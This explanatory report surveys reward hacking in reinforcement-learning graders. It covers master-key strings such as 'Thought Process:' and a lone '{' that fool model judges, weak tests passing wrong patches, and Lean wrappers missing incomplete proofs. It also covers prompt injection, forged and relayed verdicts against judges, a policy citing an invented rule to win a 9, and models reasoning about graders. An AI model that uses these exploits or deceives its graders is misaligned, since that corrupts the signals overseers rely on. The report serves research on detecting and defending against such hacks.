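A rule-based matcher converts two expressions to a common form and tests whether they are equal. A model-based matcher is a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. A hybrid matcher applies the rules first and uses the model only for answers the rules reject.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the three types on mathematics problems. The rule-based matchers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 5% to 22% of correct ones, such as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. They also did worse with stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match by rule.

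A hybrid recovers many of these answers. Unlike a veto, it rewards an answer if either part accepts it, so the model can also accept wrong answers that the rules rejected. For example, a lone "{" never equals the reference answer, so the rules always pass it to the model. The hybrid's false-positive rate for "{" is therefore the same as the model's.

Model-based matchers also make mistakes on answers that weren't designed to fool them. *Veritas* (2026) tested the language model that grades MCP-Atlas, a set of 500 agent tasks. The grader's instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4% off. On 72 tasks, it gave two different verdicts on the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

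### A more accurate matcher that failed in training

Huang and colleagues tried to improve the model in their hybrid by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%.

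They then used each version in the hybrid to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-4o graded samples of the policy's answers, but its grades did not affect the reward. With the original model, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. The policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone.

With the fine-tuned model, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long runs of meaningless text. The same thing happened on two other sets of problems:

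| Training problems | Steps before the reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades | Test score, rules alone | Test score, rules and fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 450 | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 400 | 58.7% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 200 | 41.4% | 35.9% |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the eventual damage. The policy's final science score was slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

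The fine-tuning examples help explain the failure. They all came from real attempts at problems, so none taught the model to reject a lone bracket. But the original model was also vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues submitted 13 kinds of nonsense and manipulation as answers, it accepted 23.6% of the symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish. The fine-tuned model accepted 29.5% of the symbols and 10.6% of the gibberish.

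These averages do not explain why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original. The averages may also hide a string that works much better on the fine-tuned model, since each category mixes several strings and a policy needs only one that works. In the experiment with planted exploits, for example, the fine-tuned model accepted a lone "{" far more often than the original.

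The published prompts for the two models also differ. The original model's prompt included only the two answers and told it to reject anything nonsensical, while the fine-tuned model's prompt added the question but omitted that instruction. The experiment does not show, then, that fine-tuning alone caused the failure.

Both models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and text in the answer can steer that reasoning. xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter matcher that gives its verdict directly, accepted at most about 1% of the answers in each of six main categories. When Huang and colleagues used it in the hybrid for one training run, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades.

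### Openers that pass as answers

A much larger judge can fail in the same way. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the only judge. The judge received the question, the response and a reference answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of them correct.

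Zhao and colleagues call these strings "master keys" because the same string works on many questions. They tested ten, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on five sets of questions. The table compares the results with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a test that uses ordinary answers. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any key and question set |
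|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Multi-sub RM, a fine-tuned matcher | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The first five judges have nearly the same accuracy, but their average false-positive rates range from 1.1% to 66.8%. The accuracy test doesn't detect this difference because it contains ordinary attempts at problems. If one answer in 10,000 were a bare "Thought process:", a judge that always accepted it would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

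Training changes the mix of answers a judge grades. One judge was right on 94.3% of ordinary answers, but once nearly all the policy's responses were openers, it was right on only about 10% of them. Its accuracy on the original mix could not have predicted this drop. Zhao and colleagues also trained judges that reject nearly all of these openers.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters resisted the keys better than those with 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the larger models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution rather than with the response. The judge of research ideas made a similar mistake when it filled in the policy's empty placeholders.

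Leaving the question out of the judge's input reduced false positives, which supports this explanation. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see these questions to compare the answers properly.

This may also explain why the two studies appear to conflict. Huang and colleagues found that the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted only 1.2% of their nonsense answers on average, but the instructions they gave it left out the question. A false-positive rate depends on both the judge and its instructions, so a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

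### When tests accept a wrong patch

Rewards for programming often come from hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, gives a model some software and a report of a problem with it. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), which passes if it satisfies tests taken from the developers' own fix. Training sets such as SWE-Gym work the same way.

Tests accept a wrong patch when they don't check the behaviour it gets wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, describe a patch to pandas, a data-analysis library, that passed every test even though it ignored one of a function's options.

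*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks can be deliberately exploited. Rajan gave language models the problem report, the tests and part of the correct fix, and told them to pass the tests without solving the problem. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the correct fix.

Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked an average of 57.8% over three runs. The figure for Sonnet 4 excludes three tasks on which the model submitted the correct fix. Including them would raise it to 28.6%.

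These figures depend on the attacker as well as the tests, and the 49 tasks came from only two software projects. A patch that behaves differently is also not always wrong. With Sonnet 5.5, the patch behaved differently on an input described in the problem report for only 21.8% of tasks.

A policy in training is usually not instructed to cheat, so it also matters how often ordinary but incorrect attempts pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rechecked patches from 30 leading agents. *Veritas* removed pieces, one at a time, from the correct solutions to DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with handwritten checks. The table shows these results and two measurements on training data.

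| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Passing patches that the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues rejected | 19.8% |
| DeepSWE tasks that gave full marks to a solution with a piece missing | 36 of 106 |
| Distinct passing patches on SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues confirmed as wrong | 26.1% of 1,854 |
| Passing patches in another training set that Rajan's reviewing model judged wrong | 6.9% of 873 |

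The highest score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests. Rajan's figure is lower partly because it counts only patches that fail on a case described in the problem report. One wrong patch in that training set checked for the test's exact input, and another removed security checks from a login service.

Strengthening tests can also make them reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks initially depended on details of the reference solution that other correct patches might not share. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation.

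### How weak tests affect training

The most direct evidence comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

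The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, the two groups of models' final scores differed by only 0.2 points, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. About 15% of the programs that earned reward failed the larger set of tests, and this share did not grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps.

Of those wrongly rewarded programs, 47.6% had real bugs (interval 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests or invalid test inputs. The untrained models already made the same kinds of errors, so the weak tests mostly led to rewards for existing mistakes, not to new ways of exploiting the tests.

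This is much milder than the collapse caused by "Thought process:", probably because each bug was specific to one problem, while the opener earned reward on almost any question. Correct programs also earned the same reward as buggy ones, so the reward generally did not favor the bugs. In 12% of the groups with any rewarded answers, however, every rewarded program failed the larger test set.

Test suites can also have general exploits, for instance if a program can interfere with the test run. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might find one, so the experiment does not show that weak tests are harmless.

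Zhang and colleagues also found no detectable benefit from stricter tests when they trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent. Their new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches and cut the reward on the affected tasks by about 13 points, but scores on two separate benchmarks hardly changed. Those benchmarks also have weak tests, so their scores could not measure whether the agent wrote fewer wrong patches. Another project, Arctic-SWE, reported gains from stricter tests but based them on single runs.

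Tests that reject correct patches did clearer harm. Of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues assessed, 55% had a test that rejects some correct fixes. One task required adding a warning message whose wording was not given in the report, but the hidden test accepted only the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one GRPO group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence earned the reward, and four others failed only because of the wording, so training favoured guessing the text over fixing the problem.

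Repairing or removing faulty tasks raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points, compared with training on an equal number of unaudited tasks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solves, a common shortcut, did not have the same effect. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt fails, so those tasks did little harm. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups that affected training.

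### The proof kernel and its wrapper

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel checks each inference. Software around the kernel, called a wrapper, submits the policy's file, reads the result and accepts or rejects the file as a proof.

The wrapper has to catch unfinished proofs. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof so that they can work on the rest of the file first. The file still compiles, but Lean records that the theorem depends on an assumption called sorryAx. Wrappers commonly scan for "sorry" and reject any file that contains it.

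Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found proofs that got past this scan. They tested three models on PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems. One model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, sometimes used a command that searches Lean's library for a useful result. Under certain conditions, the command left a goal unproved without producing the usual placeholder, so the incomplete proof compiled and passed the scan.

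Lean can list every axiom, or basic assumption, that a theorem depends on. Vamshi and Yang ran this check on every proof that compiled and rejected those that depended on sorryAx. They compared independent attempts with a search that used the compiler's results to choose what to try next.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the axiom check | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
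| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts added one real solution and four false ones. At 128 attempts, false proofs made up about 44% of apparent successes without the search and 43% with it, so there is little sign that the search increased their share.

The kernel had worked as designed, because Lean's record of the theorem included the missing assumption. The wrapper was at fault because it checked for a visible placeholder instead of checking that record.

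Vamshi and Yang did not train the models, so their experiment doesn't show how the behavior arose. DeepSeek, which trained this model with reinforcement learning using feedback from a proof checker, had already reported the behavior. That training may have rewarded it. The other two models produced no such proofs under the same wrapper, which suggests that a model's tendency to exploit the flaw mattered as well as the flaw itself.

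### Proving a different theorem

An axiom check cannot detect a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the task is to show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a model might prove it only for even numbers below 100. The kernel can correctly accept that proof, even though the proof does not establish the full statement.

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe building a system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Models sometimes changed "for some" to "for all" or the reverse, added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. The system involved no reinforcement learning, so this is evidence that models already tend to alter theorems in this way, and a poorly designed reward could strengthen that tendency.

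An and colleagues responded by having one verifier compare the statement word by word with the original before a second verifier examines the argument in detail. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the full system accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16%, and the result does not measure how much the statement check contributed.

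In a formal system, the wrapper can supply the theorem statement and accept only the proof from the policy. This keeps the policy from changing the statement, but someone still has to translate the original question into it. The kernel cannot check that translation because it has no access to the question.

### What an exact checker guarantees

Formal proof can also show that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers, while a test suite checks only the inputs it includes. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies formal proof to tasks from SWE-bench, asking models for code with machine-checked proofs.

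Two gaps remain. First, the specification has to describe the behaviour that matters. In a trial on 266 larger tasks, none of the proof systems could handle 22 of them because the correct patch changed nothing that the specifications could express. Second, the code covered by the proof has to match the submitted patch. In several versions of the evaluation, a judge confirms this match, so the final result depends on the judge's decision as well as the proof.

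The same division applies to the other exact checks:

| Component | What acceptance establishes | What other parts must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | The extracted answer equals the reference under the rules | The reference is right |
| Test suite | The program passed on the tested inputs | The tests cover what matters, and the program did not interfere with them |
| Proof kernel | The formal statement follows from the recorded axioms | The statement matches the question, and the axioms are acceptable |
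| Software proof checker | The code meets its specification | The specification is right, and the submitted code is the code that was checked |

Suppose the heat-pump pipeline gains a calculator. The policy writes that a house needing 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat would use 4,000 of electricity, because a heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. The calculator confirms that 12,000 divided by 3 is 4,000, but it cannot check whether the ratio of 3 that the policy supplied is realistic in a very cold winter. If the calculator's report just marks the calculation as verified, the judge may accept the whole claim when only the division has been checked.

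## How planted text and false verdicts reach the judge

A judge that accepts a whole claim because a calculator confirmed the division is relying on text from another component. Everything a judge receives is text, and the policy writes some of it. The policy can therefore use prompt injection, which means writing passages that work as instructions or verdicts instead of as part of the answer.

### Why a judge can obey the text it is grading

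A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. For a judge, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the question, the policy's answer and the other components' reports. Headings and markers show where each part begins, but they are also text, and an answer can imitate them. Developers train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. This makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out, because the model only learns a tendency to follow that priority.

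In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put simple arithmetic questions in PDF files and added a line in white type telling language models to skip the question and give a particular answer. GPT-4o judged "1 + 2 = 3" to be true without the hidden line and false with it. When the researchers gave six models screenshots of two of the files, none could see the line. It reached the models through the file's text, so a person looking at the page would not notice it.

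### Three routes to an undeserved score

Planted text can affect a judge's score in three ways:

- A direct instruction tells the judge what score to give or which criteria to use.
- A forged verdict imitates an evaluator's output. For example, an answer might end with a note that a review found every claim supported. The note contains no command, so a filter that searches for commands would miss it.
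- A relayed verdict comes from a real component that planted text has misled. The judge receives a false report from a source it is supposed to use.

In the heat-pump pipeline, suppose the policy claims that heat pumps lose no efficiency at −25 °C, which is false. It cites a web page that contains a note addressed to automatic fact-checkers. The relayed verdict then develops as follows:

1. The extractor adds the claim to its list.
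2. The retriever fetches the page.
3. The fact-checker reads the page, follows the note and marks the claim as supported.
4. The critic, which reads only the question and the answer, raises no objection to the claim.
5. The judge receives a list of supported claims and gives the answer a 9.

Because the judge never receives the note, scanning its input for suspicious text would find nothing, and a judge that resisted every direct instruction would still give the 9.

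The planted text could also be in the answer, where it might lead the extractor to omit a false claim or the critic to report no faults. The judge reads the answer too, so the text has to mislead the extractor or critic without causing the judge to lower the score.

### Attacks written by people and search programs

Most measurements of injection come from deliberate attacks. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested five judges on four tasks, including code review and choosing the better of two responses. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the judge's choice. The table shows success rates for three of the four attacks. The last column covers attacks produced by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters attacks and keeps the most effective.

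| Judge | Plain command | Command framed by relevant text | Attack found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

These models are old. Small differences between them mean little because each figure comes from 200 trials, which gives a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points. The published margins are narrower, at 3 to 5 points.

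Maloyan and Namiot considered two threat models. An attacker who could only write the submission succeeded 53.2% of the time with the search-based attack, and one who could also tamper with the judge's instructions succeeded 68.5% of the time. A policy in training is normally like the first attacker, since it writes answers and has no access to the judge's instructions.

Attacks often worked on models other than the one they were designed for. Between open models, 50.5% to 62.6% of attacks transferred, depending on the type. From open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 22.4% to 35.2% transferred.

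A related study used controls to show that the wording of an attack matters, and not just the presence of extra text. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, had two judges with 3 billion parameters choose between pairs of answers. They then added text to one answer in each pair and counted how often the judge switched to it:

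| Added text | Judge switched |
|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% to 1.5% |
| A successful attack with its tokens shuffled | 2.8% to 3.1% |
| A handwritten appeal to choose this answer | 5.1% to 5.4% |
| Text optimised to change the judge's written reasons | 15.2% to 16.7% |
| Text optimised to change the judge's choice | 31.2% to 32.4% |

Handwritten appeals succeeded about 5% of the time in this study, while plain commands succeeded 30% to 67% of the time in the other. The two studies used different judges, tasks and definitions of success, so neither figure is a general measure of how easily judges can be fooled.

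Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and found similarly wide variation in success rates. An optimised attack called JudgeDeceiver succeeded 89% to 99% of the time in its developers' tests, but only 23% to 24% of the time when Maloyan and colleagues used it as a general template. Attacks that the original version optimised on Llama 3 8B also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4.

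Other results in the review show that a judge's robustness depends heavily on its design. Short phrases that inflated scores worked better on judges that scored one answer at a time than on judges that compared two. Changing only the prompt template shifted a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A commercial judging platform from Alibaba resisted ordinary attacks, but a combination of optimised text and long irrelevant padding raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

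People or search programs wrote all these attacks to fool a judge, so the success rates don't measure how often a policy would produce such an attack.

The studies also reveal more about direct instructions than about the other two routes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies two of the attacks in Maloyan and Namiot's study as working through content and context rather than commands. However, Maloyan and Namiot describe both attacks as including a command, so the results do not isolate the effect of a forged verdict.

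### Forged verdicts that a policy learned by itself

The clearest evidence that training can produce such attacks comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train models on general user requests, with a single judge providing the whole reward. The judges were Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. As the reference evaluator, gpt-oss-120b also scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 9, but these scores did not affect the reward.

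Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning. With the judges that scored immediately, the training reward approached the maximum, but the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Both scores kept rising when the judges had learned to reason by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The score from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the policy was improving.

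Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had learned to deceive both judges, using the same strategy in every answer. In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then added a marker for the end of the response, a comment praising the refusal, and the wording of the rule, which it had invented. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b accepted that the rule prohibited the essay, and gave the refusal a 9.

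The comment is a forged verdict, and the invented rule changes the criteria the judge applies to the answer. Nobody had shown the policy either technique. Chat models already refuse some requests and cite rules when they do, so the policy may only have had to extend that behavior.

Instructions to the judge did not stop the exploit. The prompt already contained rules against manipulative answers because Liu and colleagues had seen such answers in preliminary runs. They then added rules aimed at this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it, even though its developers had trained the model to resist prompt injection.

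The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On a set of difficult prompts, it scored only 39.1%.

A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The policy added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, which biased it towards the policy's answer.

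The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers did not predict these outcomes. In the table, an agreement score of 100 is perfect.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, immediate score with a grading guide | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, learned to reason without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
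| 4B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A plausible explanation is that judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also acquired its weaknesses, so answers that fooled the smaller judge would fool gpt-oss-120b too. This would make gpt-oss-120b a poor reference evaluator, but imitation cannot fully explain why the answers also fooled GPT-4.1.

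The finding is limited because policies based on two other models performed worse on Arena-Hard-V2, and the experiment used a single judge rather than a pipeline. Adding a fact-checker might not have helped, because a refusal contains few factual claims for it to contradict.

### A mixed verifier with one weak check

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit of a composite reward. Gaia2 tests agents on tasks in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier checks every action that changes the simulated phone's state against a list of correct actions. Code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model checks free text, such as the content of a message. The agent must pass every check.

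In reinforcement learning experiments, the agent exploited an early version of this verifier on search tasks. These tasks require only one action that changes anything, sending the user the answer, so the reward depended heavily on the language model's check of that message.

The agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex code. In the published example, it promises to name the contact who shares the most events with the user, then gives convoluted conditional statements instead of a name. The language model accepted the message even though it contained no useful information.

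The code contains no obvious instruction or forged verdict, so this exploit is not strictly prompt injection. It resembles the padding that defeated Alibaba's judge, because both buried the material to be assessed in text that was hard to process. Whether the two exploits work for the same reason is unknown.

Froger and colleagues added another language-model check that assessed the message's style regardless of the task. They report that this stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments, but they give no figures for how common it was before or after.

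The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 action records, while a language model that judged everything at once agreed on 72%. This is good evidence that the programmed checks help with ordinary attempts. But the records came from agents running the benchmark, so they do not show how the verifier would perform against an agent trained to exploit it.

### How often judges follow a false report

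A relayed verdict works only if the judge follows the false report. In the exposure formula for a pipeline, $j$ is the chance that the judge does so. There is little direct evidence on $j$.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) report the closest measurement in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They gave judges answers about internet standards, and some of the answers cited a document that a newer one had replaced. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. In some conditions, the judges also received a line from a record of replacements.

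When the record was correct, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the entries, so the record wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents alone | With the false record | Correct findings lost | False record labelled as unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
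| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 96% | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 61% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 47% | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 100% | 2 |

The false record reversed between 47% and 100% of the correct findings that the judges made without it. It never led a judge to catch an error the judge had missed without it. Deleting a second random selection of entries gave similar results. The judges also caught fewer errors than they did from the documents alone when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded.

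For most of the missed errors, the judge reported no problem. When Shah and colleagues let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors. The other three judges each did so for three or fewer.

Labelling the record as an unverified note restored most of the lost findings for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the original wording, GPT-5.5 never misclassified a current document as replaced in 48 test cases. With the label, it did so 10 times, about as often as with no record. The judges seem to have ignored the record instead of weighing it against the documents, so they also failed to benefit from it when it was correct.

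*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker deference to earlier verdicts. In one experiment, judges saw human-labelled data from industry along with a wrong label. The wrong label reversed 10.18% of the judgments that had been correct without it and blocked 48% of error corrections.

In another experiment, they told eight judges that a text had previously received a low score, when in fact the score was chosen at random. Seven of the judges gave lower scores as a result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by an average of 0.71 on a five-point scale, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. Because all the invented scores were low, the experiment does not show whether a false high score would raise a judge's rating, which is the effect that would increase a policy's reward.

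Warnings helped only in some tests. Telling the judge to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect in the test with numerical scores, but a warning helped with the industry data. In the study by Shah and colleagues, warning that the record was incomplete helped three of the four judges about as much as calling the record unverified.

Telling a judge what other readers preferred can also change its choice. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, studied decision models, which return a choice or score without writing an explanation. They asked Perplexity Decider which of two texts was funnier and told it that 80% of readers preferred one. When they said instead that 80% preferred the other text, the model's choice changed for 40.4% of pairs, even though they had instructed it to judge only the texts. Repeating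 an identical request changed the choice for 0.08%. Humour has no correct answer, so following other readers is less clearly a mistake than accepting a false fact-check.

A summary of several reports can be especially misleading. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), language models classified network traffic using tools that an attacker might have corrupted. The models tended to agree with the majority of tools, and they deferred to a single confident summary calculated from the corrupted results.

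Providing a reliable check did not solve the problem. One version of the system adopted the corrupted label after further review in 307 cases, and in all of them a trust score pointed to the right answer. Yet in 88% of those cases, the model cited the check behind that score as support for the wrong label. A fixed rule using the same score never made this mistake.

However, Shah and colleagues cite research in which judges often ignored an incorrect reference answer. A second judge with access to the underlying evidence can also overrule the first. *OmniStepBench* (2026) had a meta-judge recheck suspicious passing scores against the record of the agent's actions. The meta-judge rejected 143 of them, including some where the first judge had mistaken text that looked like a tool call for a real one. The rejected scores were all errors only if the meta-judge was right each time.

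Even a judge that ignores other components may repeat their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) selected 84 cases in which a decision model was confident and wrong, then tested language-model judges on them. The judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This agreement came from a shared weakness, not deference, but it would have the same effect on the reward in a pipeline.

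The harm from relayed verdicts depends heavily on $j$, which is uncertain. In the earlier example of an unreliable web page, the fact-checker passes about 1.54 bad answers per training step. The judges in the study by Shah and colleagues missed 63% to 100% of the errors hidden by the false record. At those rates, between 0.96 and 1.54 of the bad answers would earn the reward. If the judge followed only 10% of false verdicts, the figure would be 0.15. That is less than the 0.20 that earn the reward because confident prose fools the judge directly, so relayed verdicts would no longer be the main concern.

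None of these deference experiments trained a policy or used a false report caused by the text under evaluation. Shah and colleagues also gave their judges both documents, whereas the heat-pump judge receives the fact-checker's verdicts without the web pages behind them, so it has less evidence for noticing a mistake. Training could also raise $j$, because the policy earns reward only for the false verdicts that the judge follows and will learn to produce more of those.

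## Policies that reason about their graders

The exposure formula assumes the policy finds an exploit, such as a lone "{", by chance. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can include guesses about what the grader will accept. An output that would almost never appear by chance can then become common before it has earned any reward.

Suppose the heat-pump pipeline accepts a certain kind of fake citation 90% of the time, but the policy would write one by accident in only 1 in 100,000 answers. In a training step of 256 answers, the exploit is rewarded an average of 256 × 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.0023 times, or about once every 430 steps. Now suppose that in 5% of its answers the policy reasons about how the fact-checker works, and in a fifth of those it arrives at the fake citation. It now writes the fake citation in 1% of its answers, and the exploit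 is rewarded 2.3 times per step, a thousand times as often. These numbers are invented, but they show how a flaw that looked too rare to matter can become urgent without any change in the fact-checker.

GRPO normally rewards the reasoning that led to an exploit along with the exploit itself. Rewarding an output such as "{" makes that output more common, but rewarding a line of thought such as "the checker only looks up the title, so any real title will do" may also make the policy more likely to consider what a checker looks up. That habit is just as useful against a critic or a test suite. Fixing the fact-checker would not remove it, which is one reason some defences limit what a policy learns from detected hacks.

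### From accidents to deliberate exploits

Accidental exploits still happen. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention them, which required no information about the reward model.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a shift from accidental exploits to models that reason about how they are evaluated and take several steps to get a high score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had found models exploiting bugs in its scoring code, although the same models disavowed cheating when asked. A clearer explanation of what the user wanted did not help. In METR figures that MIRI reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95%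 when models were asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and disregarded the user.

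On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two of the checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. Reading the written reasoning therefore misses some cases. Monitoring the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 revealed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

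### How to measure reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can habitually skip difficult tests without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. The reward-seeking model then acts exactly like one that wants to do what its developers intended, so an experimenter can only tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about the grader.

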